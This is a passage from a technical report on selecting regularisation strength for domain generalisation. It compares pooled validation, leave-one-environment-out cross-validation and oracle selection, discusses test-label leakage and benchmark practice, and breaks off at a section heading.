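# Choosing regularisation strength for an unseen environment: cross-validation over training environments compared with oracle selection

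## The problem and the three ways to choose

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that trains predictors on several sources of data to work on a source missing from training. Pathology is a standard example. A laboratory has scanned slides of lymph-node tissue from a few hospitals, labelled by pathologists, and wants software that can tell whether a small square of a slide contains tumour. Other hospitals will use the software, and their slides look different. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to how each hospital processes and stains tissue and digitises the slides.

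The drop in accuracy can be large. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, includes a version of this task called Camelyon17, with patches of tissue from five hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a neural network on patches from three of them. The network classified about 97% of patches from those three hospitals correctly, including patches not used in training, but only 79% and 67% of patches from the other two. Half the patches show tumour, so random guessing would score 50%.

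Before training, the researchers had to choose the weight decay, which controls how strongly training pushes the network's weights towards zero. They took 0.01 from the *WILDS* baseline. Perhaps a larger or smaller value would have worked better at the two new hospitals. Labelled patches from those hospitals would let the researchers check, but a laboratory usually has none. Expert annotation takes time and money, as Vardi and colleagues point out, and the laboratory may not yet know which hospital will use the network next.

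### Environments, and what it means to do well in a new one

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera location or one image style. Much of the literature calls this a "domain". Environment $e$ has a joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ (here, the patch) and labels $Y$ (here, tumour or no tumour). Two environments can differ in the distribution of the inputs, in how labels depend on inputs, or in both, and a new stain mostly changes the inputs.

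*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows and camels to illustrate a link between input and label that varies. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. A classifier can do well in both countries by treating green as a sign of cow, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The difference between 80% and 90% is useful because it shows that the link between green and cow changes from place to place while the shape of a cow does not, and shuffling the two sets together discards that information.

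In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled data from $m$ training environments and no data from the test environment, on which the finished model will be evaluated. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, trace the formal problem to work by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011 on classifying cells in blood samples, where a classifier trained on earlier patients did not generalise to new ones. The related problem of domain adaptation is easier because the learner gets some data from the test environment, usually without labels.

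"Doing well" in a new environment has two common meanings. Write $R_e(f)$ for the expected loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume a meta-distribution $Q$, a distribution from which all environments come, training and test alike, and aim at the average:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(f)].$$

Arjovsky and colleagues instead aim to minimise the worst-case risk, $\max_e R_e(f)$, over every environment that could arise. A predictor that works at nineteen hospitals out of twenty and fails at the last can do well on average but very badly in the worst case. A rule for choosing settings has to serve one of these goals, and it is easy to lose track of which.

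The simplest way to train is to pool the data from all the training environments and minimise the average error, ignoring which environment each example came from. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline for the rest of this report.

### What the regularisation strength does

Most methods fit one template. With $\hat R_e(f)$ for the average loss on the training examples from environment $e$, training returns

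$$\hat f_\lambda = \arg\min_f \;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\hat R_e(f) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(f),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the regularisation strength. (If the environments are of equal size, the first term is the pooled average that ERM minimises.) At $\lambda = 0$ the predictor fits the training data as closely as it can. As $\lambda$ grows the penalty counts for more, until the data hardly matter.

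A complexity penalty, such as weight decay, limits the predictor's flexibility without considering which environment each example came from, so ERM with weight decay is still ERM. An invariance penalty penalises differences in the predictor's behaviour across training environments.

Vardi and colleagues add an invariance penalty that measures how far apart the network's internal representations of patches lie for each pair of training hospitals. They set the penalty's weight to $\lambda = 1.5$ in all their experiments and do not explain how they chose that value. Prior knowledge seldom narrows the choice much. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) searches weight decay from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the penalty weight for invariant risk minimisation (the method of Arjovsky and colleagues) from 0.1 to 100,000.

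A toy case shows why $\lambda$ cannot be chosen by minimising the training loss. A predictor has a single weight $w$, and three training hospitals have losses $(w-1)^2$, $(w-2)^2$ and $(w-3)^2$, so their best weights are 1, 2 and 3. Minimising the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda w^2$ gives $w = 2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 2 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.6 at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 1 at $\lambda = 1$. The training loss is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, and no other penalty could lower it, because the unpenalised fit already minimises it. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore requires another criterion. The best choice also depends on the new hospital. Setting $\lambda = 1$ is perfect for a hospital whose best weight is 1, but any penalty does harm at one whose best weight is 3.

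### The three selection rules

In practice, the candidate pool $\Lambda$ is a finite set of settings, and a selection rule scores each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. Three rules recur in the literature, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz present all three with the assumption behind each. Let $A_e(f)$ be the accuracy of $f$ on labelled examples from environment $e$ that were not used to train $f$. Let $\hat f_\lambda^{(-e)}$ be the predictor trained with $\lambda$ on every training environment except $e$, and let $t$ be the test environment.

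Pooled validation sets aside some examples from each training environment, trains on the rest, and scores each candidate on the examples set aside:

$$S_{\text{pool}}(\lambda) = \sum_{e=1}^{m}\frac{n_e}{n}\,A_e(\hat f_\lambda),$$

with $n_e$ validation examples from environment $e$ and $n$ in total, so that large environments weigh more. All the examples it scores come from environments that also supplied training data. The rule makes sense if test data resemble training data. It is cheap, needing one training run per candidate, and popular: according to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor readings, most studies in that field use it. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) relies on it exclusively, for hyperparameters and for the moment at which to stop training.

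Pooled validation only has to rank the candidates correctly, so the gap on Camelyon17 between 97% accuracy on familiar hospitals and 67% on a new one does not by itself show that it selects badly. If its score were thirty points too high for every candidate, it would still pick the best one. Pooled validation fails when the candidates that do best in familiar environments are the wrong ones for a new environment, as with the classifier that learned to rely on green pasture.

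Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation tries to test for exactly that. It leaves each training environment out of training in turn and averages the accuracies on the environments left out:

$$S_{\text{loo}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}A_e\big(\hat f_\lambda^{(-e)}\big).$$

A final training run then uses the winning $\lambda$ on all $m$ environments. This rule uses the same data as pooled validation but needs $m$ runs per candidate. It is justified if training and test environments all come from the meta-distribution $Q$ and the goal is average performance under $Q$, because a hospital left out of training then stands in for a future one. Li and colleagues prefer the rule for this reason. The assumption is strong, and Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, warns that the differences among the training environments may not represent the difference between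 them and a new one. Even if the assumption holds, three hospitals are a small sample from $Q$.

Oracle selection scores each candidate on labelled examples from the test environment itself:

$$S_{\text{orc}}(\lambda) = A_t(\hat f_\lambda).$$

Oracle selection assumes that test labels are available, which the problem definition rules out, so the accuracy it yields depends on information that a deployer does not have. It is still used. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) describes model selection as a learning task in its own right and then uses the oracle.

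*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends oracle selection as the more realistic rule because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little data from the place where it will run. That is probably true of careful hospitals, but checking one finished model differs from using labels from that place to choose among many candidates. A laboratory that has those labels could also train on them, and it would then be solving an easier problem than domain generalisation.

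The toy case shows how much the rules' choices can differ. We keep the three training hospitals, use the pool $\Lambda = \{0, 0.25, 1\}$, and assume that each hospital supplies unlimited data and that the new hospital's best weight is 1. The scores below are average losses, so lower is better.

| $\lambda$ | Weight after training | Pooled validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
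| 0 | 2.0 | **0.67** | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.83 | **1.47** | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 2.04 | **0.00** |

Each rule picks a different candidate. With unlimited data, pooled validation just reproduces the training loss, so it favours no penalty. With few patches per hospital it would favour some penalty, since a closer fit then also fits noise. Leaving hospitals out mildly favours some shrinkage. The oracle picks $\lambda = 1$, but only because this new hospital is at 1. If it were at 3, the oracle's losses would be 1.00, 1.96 and 4.00, and it would pick no penalty, while the other two columns would be unchanged.

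### Why an algorithm without a rule is incomplete

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz object to the long-standing practice of treating the choice among these rules as a detail of experimental design. They found that some researchers used heuristics whose behaviour nobody had studied, and that others did not report how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data. If one method's developers tuned on the test environment and another's did not, a reader may credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the tuning.

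Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that selecting hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, because any parameter of a model can be treated as a hyperparameter. Every learning problem needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. In ordinary supervised learning, one can select hyperparameters on a validation set drawn from the test distribution. In domain generalisation no such set exists, so deciding what to assume is central to the problem. They therefore call an algorithm incomplete if it has a free $\lambda$ and no method for setting it, and they recommend that whoever proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its hyperparameters.

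"At least as hard" is perhaps too strong for a single $\lambda$, since trying twenty values takes little work. The difficulty is the lack of data from the unseen environment, and the argument holds without the stronger claim. It is also compatible with limited use of oracle selection, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept as a way to study an incomplete algorithm, provided that researchers label the results as oracle results, limit access to the test environment, and do not compare the results with baselines tuned without that access. A fixed value such as $\lambda = 1.5$ is also a sort of selection rule, but readers can trust it only if they know where the value came from.

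### The benchmarks

Experiments on this question often use the same six image benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included five of them in DomainBed, their software for comparing algorithms and selection rules under equal conditions. The sixth is *SVIRO* (Dias Da Cruz, Wasenmüller and colleagues, 2020), a set of synthetic images of car interiors.

| Benchmark | Task | Environments | What varies |
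|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits in two classes | Three artificial mixtures | How strongly, and in which direction, colour goes with the label |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | Image style |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | Four photo collections | Scene and viewpoint |
| Office-Home | 65 kinds of object | Art, clipart, product pictures, real photos | Image style |
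| Terra Incognita | Ten classes of wild animal photos | Four camera-trap locations | Location |
| SVIRO | Occupancy of car rear seats | Ten vehicles | Vehicle interior |

Colored MNIST differs from the other DomainBed datasets because its environments change the relation between image and label. In the others, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image. A rule that copes with one kind of change may fail on the other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt how realistic some of these tasks are, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

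Experimenters usually hold out each environment of a benchmark in turn as the test environment and average the results. Researchers often also call this procedure "leave-one-domain-out", although it evaluates finished models rather than selecting among them. For each test environment, cross-validation uses only the remaining environments. On PACS, three remain and cross-validation holds out one of them at a time, so every score in $S_{\text{loo}}$ comes from a model trained on two.

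## Why tuning on the test environment gives an optimistic figure

Suppose an experimenter holds out the sketches in PACS, trains twenty networks with different regularisation strengths on the other three styles, scores each network on labelled sketches and reports the best score. A deployer who trains the same twenty networks but has no labelled sketches should expect to do worse, for two reasons. First, scores from a finite set of examples are noisy, so the highest of the twenty is usually too high. Second, even if the scores were exact, the experimenter could use them to find which strength suits sketches, while the deployer has to choose without them.

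The distinction matters because fresh examples from the test environment get rid of the luck and leave the knowledge where it was.

### The luck of the winner

If twenty candidates each have a true accuracy of 80% in the test environment and are each scored on 500 labelled examples, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score would average about 83.3%, which is 3.3 points above the true accuracy. The excess would be about 4.5 points with 100 candidates and 500 examples, and about 1.1 points with 20 candidates and 5,000 examples.

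This calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. They are not, because the experimenter scores every candidate on the same 500 examples. If the sample happens to contain many easy sketches, all twenty scores rise together, and a rise that all of them share cannot decide which one wins. Only examples on which candidates differ can do that. If the scores have pairwise correlation $\rho$ and standard error $\sigma$, the expected winning score among $K$ equally good candidates is roughly

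$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat A_k\big] \approx A + c_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $A$ is their true accuracy and $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws (1.87 for $K=20$). Suppose that for any two candidates, exactly one is right on 10% of the examples. Then $\rho$ is about 0.69 and the excess drops from 3.3 points to 1.9.

In a linear model, neighbouring values of $\lambda$ give nearly identical predictors, so a fine grid inflates the figure much less than the number of values suggests. Neural networks trained with neighbouring values differ more, since each training run can also have its own random starting point. The excess also shrinks when the candidates really differ in quality, because a candidate ten points better than the rest can be selected without a lucky score.

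The experimenter can remove this bias by picking the winner on one set of labelled sketches and scoring it again on another. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, so the second score is right on average. The winner may still be a poor choice, because noise in the first scores also affects which candidate wins.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied both effects in classification problems where training and test data come from the same distribution. In one experiment they fixed the training set and selected two hyperparameters, one of them a regularisation strength, on each of 100 validation sets of 64 examples. Some of the selected settings made the classifier severely underfit, and others made it severely overfit. With 256 examples per validation set, the selected settings were much closer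 to the best one.

Tuning can overfit a selection criterion, just as training can overfit a training loss. Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 small training sets and used an optimiser to adjust the hyperparameters to reduce the cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 or 40 steps and then slowly rose as the optimiser began to fit noise in the sample. The risk of this overfitting grows with the number of hyperparameters. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 input features, giving each feature its own scale instead of one shared scale improved the cross-validation criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), but the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. A search over one $\lambda$ is much less prone to this problem.

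Some researchers tune hyperparameters once on all their data, then estimate accuracy by cross-validation with those values fixed, so each test fold has already influenced the tuning. Cawley and Talbot also measured the resulting bias by comparing this procedure with one that repeats the tuning inside each fold. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all thirteen of their benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. These differences are small, but the classifiers that people compare on such benchmarks often differ by no more.

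### What the labels reveal

The toy case with three training hospitals, whose best weights are 1, 2 and 3, has unlimited data, so there is no sampling noise. Suppose the new hospital's best weight is 1 or 3, with equal probability. Oracle selection picks $\lambda=1$ in the first case and $\lambda=0$ in the second, with an average loss of 0.50. Someone who has only the training hospitals sees identical data in both cases, so they have to use the same $\lambda$. Their best choice is $\lambda=0$, with an average loss of 1.00; the other two candidates average 1.16 and 2.00. Neither more data from the training hospitals nor a fresh test set would help.

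In terms of accuracy, with the training data held fixed and $t$ ranging over the environments that might come next,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} A_t(\hat f_\lambda)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t(\hat f_\lambda)\big].$$

The left side is the average figure from exact oracle selection, and the right side is the best average that any choice based on the training environments can achieve. The two are equal only if a single strength is best in almost every environment.

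The model chosen by oracle selection does reach the reported accuracy in the test environment. But a deployer without labels from that environment would have no reason to choose that model, so the figure does not predict the accuracy the deployer will get.

Cawley and Talbot found the same kind of optimism without any change of environment. A popular procedure for a suite of benchmarks tuned the hyperparameters separately on five training sets, took the median of the five results and used it for every training set in the suite. Examples from those five training sets also appeared in later test sets, which could explain the low error rates, so Cawley and Talbot tested the procedure on artificial data with no overlap. They used 100 training sets of 64 examples and a separate test set of 4,096, and repeated the whole comparison 100 times. The median procedure still gave clearly lower error than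 tuning on each training set alone. The median of five choices varies less than a single choice, but a user with only one training set cannot compute it.

### When the oracle is an upper bound

The *oracle gap* is the accuracy under oracle selection minus the accuracy under a rule that sees only training environments, for the same candidate pool. It cannot be negative if both rules choose from the same trained models and the oracle's scores are the exact accuracies in the test environment, because the oracle then takes the maximum over a set that includes the other rule's choice. In that case the gap also equals the other rule's *regret*, which is the accuracy of the best candidate in the pool minus that of the candidate the rule selected.

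Experiments rarely meet both conditions. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 networks per algorithm and test environment, with randomly drawn hyperparameters, and allowed the oracle one query per network. Each query returns the network's accuracy at the end of training, so the oracle cannot pick an earlier checkpoint that happens to suit the test environment. A rule that allows early stopping has more checkpoints to choose from. They also used 20% of the test environment's data for selection and the other 80% for the final evaluation, so the selected network's luck on the selection data does not inflate the reported accuracy.

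Under these rules ERM scored 67.1% on Office-Home with oracle selection and 67.5% with pooled validation. Each figure has a standard error of 0.5, so the difference is well within noise, and over all seven datasets the oracle came out about two points ahead. Oracle selection probably did no better on Office-Home partly because it validates on fewer images. Office-Home has 15,588 images in four environments, so a fifth of one environment is on average about 780 images, and an accuracy near 67% measured on 780 images has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Pooled validation uses a fifth of each of the three training environments, roughly three times as many images. If the candidates rank in nearly the same order in all four environments, the larger sample improves selection more than using the test environment does. Cawley and Talbot make the general point that a criterion with low variance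 can select better than an unbiased one, because selection only requires ranking the best candidate first.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that oracle results can be pessimistic as well as optimistic, because the query limit reduces the number of settings considered. But some limit is necessary. Choosing one of 20 candidates reveals at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the test labels. If the oracle could also choose among 50 checkpoints of every run, there would be 1,000 candidates and the maximum would rise to about 10 bits. With no limit, an experimenter could repeatedly make small changes to the network and keep those that raised test accuracy, which amounts to slowly training on the test environment. As an alternative to limiting queries, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to each accuracy before revealing it, a technique from differential privacy.

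### A restricted oracle that allows early stopping

The final checkpoint is sometimes a bad one to judge. In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) assembled ten time-series benchmarks, including brain recordings and sign-language videos. Nobody knows beforehand how many training steps a given setting needs on real data like these, so they trained every network past the point of overfitting. The final checkpoints then did poorly everywhere, so oracle selection from final checkpoints alone reveals little about the method.

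Their solution is a restricted oracle with two stages. Within each run, validation examples from the training environments determine which checkpoint to keep. The oracle then compares the 20 selected checkpoints on labelled examples from the test environment. This still uses one query per run, and test labels don't affect when training stops.

For their three synthetic datasets, they went back to using the final checkpoint. Those datasets contain a misleading feature that is easy to learn and predicts the label well in the training environments, so accuracy there is high early in training, while the network relies on that feature. Keeping the checkpoint that had the highest accuracy in those environments would discard whatever an invariance penalty achieved later.

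On the five real datasets that tested classification in an unseen environment, moving from pooled validation to the restricted oracle raised the average accuracy of each of the nine algorithms by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy on a single dataset sometimes fell, however. On the sign-language videos, ERM rose from 53.4% to 58.2%, but invariant risk minimisation fell from 45.0% to 43.6%. Both rules choose from essentially the same checkpoints here, so the fall is probably due to noise in the oracle's scores.

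In the same results, mixing selection methods would exaggerate the benefit of spectral decoupling, a method that penalises large network outputs. It averaged 66.2% under pooled validation, against 66.4% for ERM, and 68.8% under the restricted oracle, against 68.3% for ERM. Comparing its oracle result with ERM's pooled-validation result would give a gain of 2.4 points. Using the same selection method for both gives a gain of 0.5 points under the oracle and a loss of 0.2 points under pooled validation.

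### How much leaks, and how to reduce it

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect without DomainBed's split between selection and evaluation data. Their oracle takes the highest test accuracy across all hyperparameter settings, so both chance and knowledge of the test environment raise its figure. They call the excess over the pooled-validation figure "leakage".

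They used two large image collections with six environments each: DomainNet, whose environments differ in image style, and NICO++, whose environments differ in background and conditions. They divided each collection into two groups of three environments, trained on one group and tested on the other. They also varied how many test environments shared a single choice of settings.

| Test environments | Accuracy with pooled validation (%) | Leakage, one test environment per choice | Two | Three |
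|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 39.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 41.64 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 76.71 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Luck alone probably does not explain the largest of these numbers. NICO++ has 88,866 images, or nearly 15,000 per environment, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.36 points. Even with twenty candidates whose errors were fully independent, the excess would be only about 0.7 points, and it is smaller when the candidates are scored on the same images.

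Leakage falls as the number of test environments grows. If the oracle maximises average accuracy, this direction follows from arithmetic, because a single setting for three environments cannot beat three settings chosen separately. In the experiment, leakage fell by between 35% and 79% with three test environments. When the oracle chose one setting for quick drawings, real photos and sketches together, accuracy on real photos stayed almost as high as with a separate choice, but accuracy on quick drawings dropped to 10.81%, below the 11.09% that pooled validation achieved.

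Yu and colleagues therefore recommend judging each trained model on several test environments. This is also closer to how people use such models, since a laboratory would usually send one tumour classifier to many hospitals rather than tune one for each.

Leakage may explain only part of the difference between oracle selection and pooled validation. Pooled validation may be a poor rule, and a better rule that also uses only training environments might recover some of the difference. Only the difference that remains with the best such rule depends on knowing the test labels, and these measurements do not separate the two parts.

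### Test data in the search range

Selection can follow the protocol exactly and still benefit from test labels used earlier. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher can use test results to choose the range of hyperparameters and then run the standard procedure within that range. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues describe the same problem as querying the test environment through human intervention.

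The effect could be strong for the penalty weight of invariant risk minimisation. DomainBed's range for this weight spans six orders of magnitude, and the search samples it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about three of 20 draws land in any one order of magnitude. A researcher who has seen that weights between 1,000 and 10,000 work well in the test environment could narrow the range to that interval. All 20 candidates would then be good, and even a rule that selected among them at random would look excellent. The researcher could still truthfully report that selection used only training environments.

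Adjusting a range can be legitimate. Yu and colleagues lowered the range of one penalty weight by a factor of ten because the training loss would not decrease with larger values, a problem anyone can observe without test data. As a safeguard, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues recommend a range wide enough to cover all the values that could be relevant, though deciding how wide that is takes judgement.

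Yu and colleagues also count pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as leakage. On Office-Home, training only the last layer of a pretrained network gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% from training the whole network, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from the pretrained weights. This confuses comparisons between algorithms, but it does not make the accuracy unattainable, because a deployer can download the same weights.

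### Current practice, and what oracle results are good for

Papers still use different selection rules. Of the 2025 and 2026 papers mentioned earlier, two use or defend oracle selection and one relies on pooled validation alone. Yu and colleagues still use pooled validation for their own rankings of algorithms, though they doubt that it is the best guide.

Oracle selection especially favours methods that include ERM as a special case. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* proposes a method whose training updates can differ from ERM's by a distance that depends on a parameter $\kappa$, and the method becomes ERM as $\kappa$ goes to zero. A penalised method likewise becomes ERM at $\lambda=0$. If the pool includes a setting equivalent to ERM, an exact oracle cannot do worse than ERM with the same remaining settings, whatever effect the penalty has. Even a penalty that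 shifted accuracy up or down at random would appear to beat ERM. A small advantage under oracle selection is therefore weak evidence for a method unless ERM had an equally large pool and the same access to test labels.

Published scores can be hard to interpret without knowing how the settings were selected. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report that their method reaches 76% in the Colored MNIST environment where the relation between colour and label is reversed, while ERM, invariant risk minimisation and four other methods fall to about 10%. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues saw the same fall on their synthetic tasks, which have a similar reversal, but only when they selected on training environments. With oracle selection, two invariance methods scored between about 50% and 64%. A baseline of 10% therefore reflects the selection rule as well as the algorithm,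 and the full difference can be credited to a new method only if its settings were also chosen using training environments alone.

The best argument for publishing oracle results, clearly labelled, also comes from these synthetic tasks. A method can fail in a new environment because none of its candidates works there, or because the selection rule does not choose a candidate that does. Results from training-environment selection alone do not show which failure occurred. In one task, each signal has a low-frequency component that agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples, and a high-frequency component that agrees in 75% of examples everywhere. Under pooled validation, all nine algorithms scored about 10% because the selected models relied on the low frequencies. Under oracle selection, ERM scored only 12.1%, but invariant risk minimisation reached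 58.8%, and variance risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in loss between environments, reached 63.7%. Those two methods had produced models that made some use of the high frequencies, but pooled validation did not select them. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore argue for studying how to train a good model separately from how to select one.

However, an oracle score should be compared with chance. In the other two synthetic tasks, which use sequences of coloured digits, the same two methods scored between 49.7% and 52.7% under oracle selection. Both tasks have only two classes, so guessing gives 50%, and these scores are close to chance even though they are well above 10%. A penalty strong enough to make the network ignore its input would score about the same.

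## How leave-one-environment-out cross-validation works

A laboratory with no labelled slides from the new hospital can still test its method by treating each hospital it already has data from, in turn, as the new one.

### The procedure

With $m$ training environments and a candidate pool $\Lambda$, the steps are:

1. Fix everything the search will not vary, such as the network architecture and the number of training steps, and decide how step 4 will combine accuracies.
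2. For each $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$ and each training environment $e$, train a model with $\lambda$ on the other $m-1$ environments, starting afresh.
3. Measure that model's accuracy $a_e(\lambda)$ on labelled examples from $e$.
4. For each $\lambda$, combine the $m$ accuracies into one score, usually their mean.
5. Choose the $\lambda$ with the highest score.
6. Train a final model with that $\lambda$ on all $m$ environments and discard the models from step 2.

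The fresh start in step 2 applies to every operation that learns from data, including preprocessing. Zaveri trains a classifier of product reviews on word counts, and rebuilds the vocabulary for each fit from only the training reviews for that fit. A vocabulary built once from all the reviews would include words typical of the left-out product category, and those words would not be available if the category were truly new.

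Medical statisticians call this method internal-external validation. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of models for patients with HIV, built on data from treatment programmes in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi and checked by leaving out one country at a time. The same guide recommends developing the final model on data from all patients, as in step 6. That final run has no left-out environment to show when training should stop, so step 1 fixes the number of training steps. Alternatively, this number can be treated as another hyperparameter.

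### What it costs

With $m$ training environments and $|\Lambda|$ candidate strengths, leave-one-environment-out cross-validation takes $m|\Lambda|+1$ training runs. Pooled validation takes $|\Lambda|$, plus one if the researcher retrains on all the data at the selected strength. With three environments and 20 strengths, that is 61 runs compared with 20 or 21.

If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the difference in training time is smaller, because each inner fit uses only two thirds of the data and the 61 fits take as long as 41 full ones. This reduction does not apply when every fit runs for the same number of steps, as in DomainBed and in Zaveri's experiments.

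A researcher could instead use the extra fits to compare more strengths by pooled validation. With three training environments, comparing 20 strengths by leaving environments out takes about as many fits as comparing 60 by pooled validation. Zaveri points out that the two rules use unequal computation when given the same candidates, and leaves open which would perform better with equal computation. As a compromise, one of Zaveri's rules first screens the candidates, using pooled validation to reduce 64 to 16, and only those 16 need the further fits. This takes $64 + 3\times 16 + 1 = 113$ fits, instead of 193 without screening. Using a single fixed validation environment would take even fewer fits.

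### The outer loop in a benchmark

A benchmark repeats this procedure for each test environment in the rotation described earlier. When sketches are the test environment in PACS, cross-validation trains on two of the other three styles at a time and scores the model on the third. The researcher then trains on all three with the chosen strength, evaluates once on sketches, and starts again with the next test environment.

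Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of fits for such nested designs. For a benchmark with $E$ environments it comes to

$$E\,\big((E-1)\,|\Lambda| + 1\big),$$

or 244 for PACS with 20 strengths. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, who select by pooled validation, need 240 runs for a benchmark of this size even though they repeat everything with three random seeds. Leaving environments out would raise their total to 732.

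Half of the inner fits are redundant if every test environment uses the same candidates and seeds. A model trained on art and photos can be scored on cartoons when sketches are the test environment, and on sketches when cartoons are the test environment. Sharing these models reduces the 732 runs to 372. Large comparisons still require a lot of compute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets with three repetitions.

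The test environment must stay out of every inner fit and every inner score. The inner and outer loops look alike, so they are easy to merge by mistake. A researcher who leaves out each of the four PACS styles in turn, picks the strength with the best average score and reports that average is using oracle selection, with one choice shared by four test environments.

A less obvious leak can occur even when each search is correctly nested. If the researcher averages the inner scores from all four searches, one per test environment, to choose a single strength for the whole benchmark, the strength used when testing on sketches depends partly on accuracies measured on sketches, because sketches were a training environment in the other three searches. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the strength separately for each test environment.

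The name "leave-one-domain-out" cross-validation can also refer to the outer loop, which rotates the test environment. *DSP-Reg* (2026), which proposes a new regularisation method, uses the name this way and tunes with pooled validation inside that loop. Benchmarks do not always rotate the test environment. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) rotates it on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita but keeps the original split on Camelyon17 and Colored MNIST, because rotation would destroy the intended contrast between training and test data.

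### What the score estimates

Let $G_k(\lambda)$ be the expected accuracy, in a newly drawn environment, of a model trained with $\lambda$ on $k$ environments, where all $k+1$ environments are independent draws from the meta-distribution $Q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{loo}}(\lambda)\big] = G_{m-1}(\lambda).$$

Leaving out environment $e$ gives a model trained on $m-1$ draws from $Q$ and scored on another independent draw, so by definition its accuracy $a_e(\lambda)$ has expectation $G_{m-1}(\lambda)$. The mean of the $m$ accuracies has the same expectation, even though they are not independent of one another. Geras and Sutton (2013) prove this in *Multiple-source cross-validation* and contrast the method with ordinary cross-validation, which assigns examples to folds at random. Random folds put every environment on both sides of the split, so they estimate accuracy in environments the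 model was trained on.

Geras and Sutton compared random folds with folds that leave out whole categories, using Amazon reviews from ten product categories and a simple classifier that judged whether a review was positive. Random folds underestimated the error on a new category, and more data did not correct this. Leaving out whole categories slightly overestimated the error, but the estimate converged to the true error as the number of categories or reviews grew.

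Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognise 17 labels on four of the sources and tested them on the fifth, using each source in turn as the test source. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They averaged it over the labels in two ways, which gave eight comparisons across the four classifiers. Random folds overestimated the AUC in the new source by an average of 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the comparison. When sources were left out instead, the average error was between −0.03 and 0.01.

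An average error near zero is limited evidence of low bias when it comes from only five test sources. For one neural network, the average was −0.006, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so the average had a standard error of about 0.06. The errors varied more with left-out sources than with random folds in seven of the eight comparisons. Even so, left-out sources gave a lower root mean square error, which combines bias and spread, in all eight.

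Both experiments assessed accuracy estimates for given classifiers. Choosing $\lambda$ uses the same scores for a different purpose, and the equation above applies to the model a laboratory will deploy only with three qualifications.

### One environment fewer

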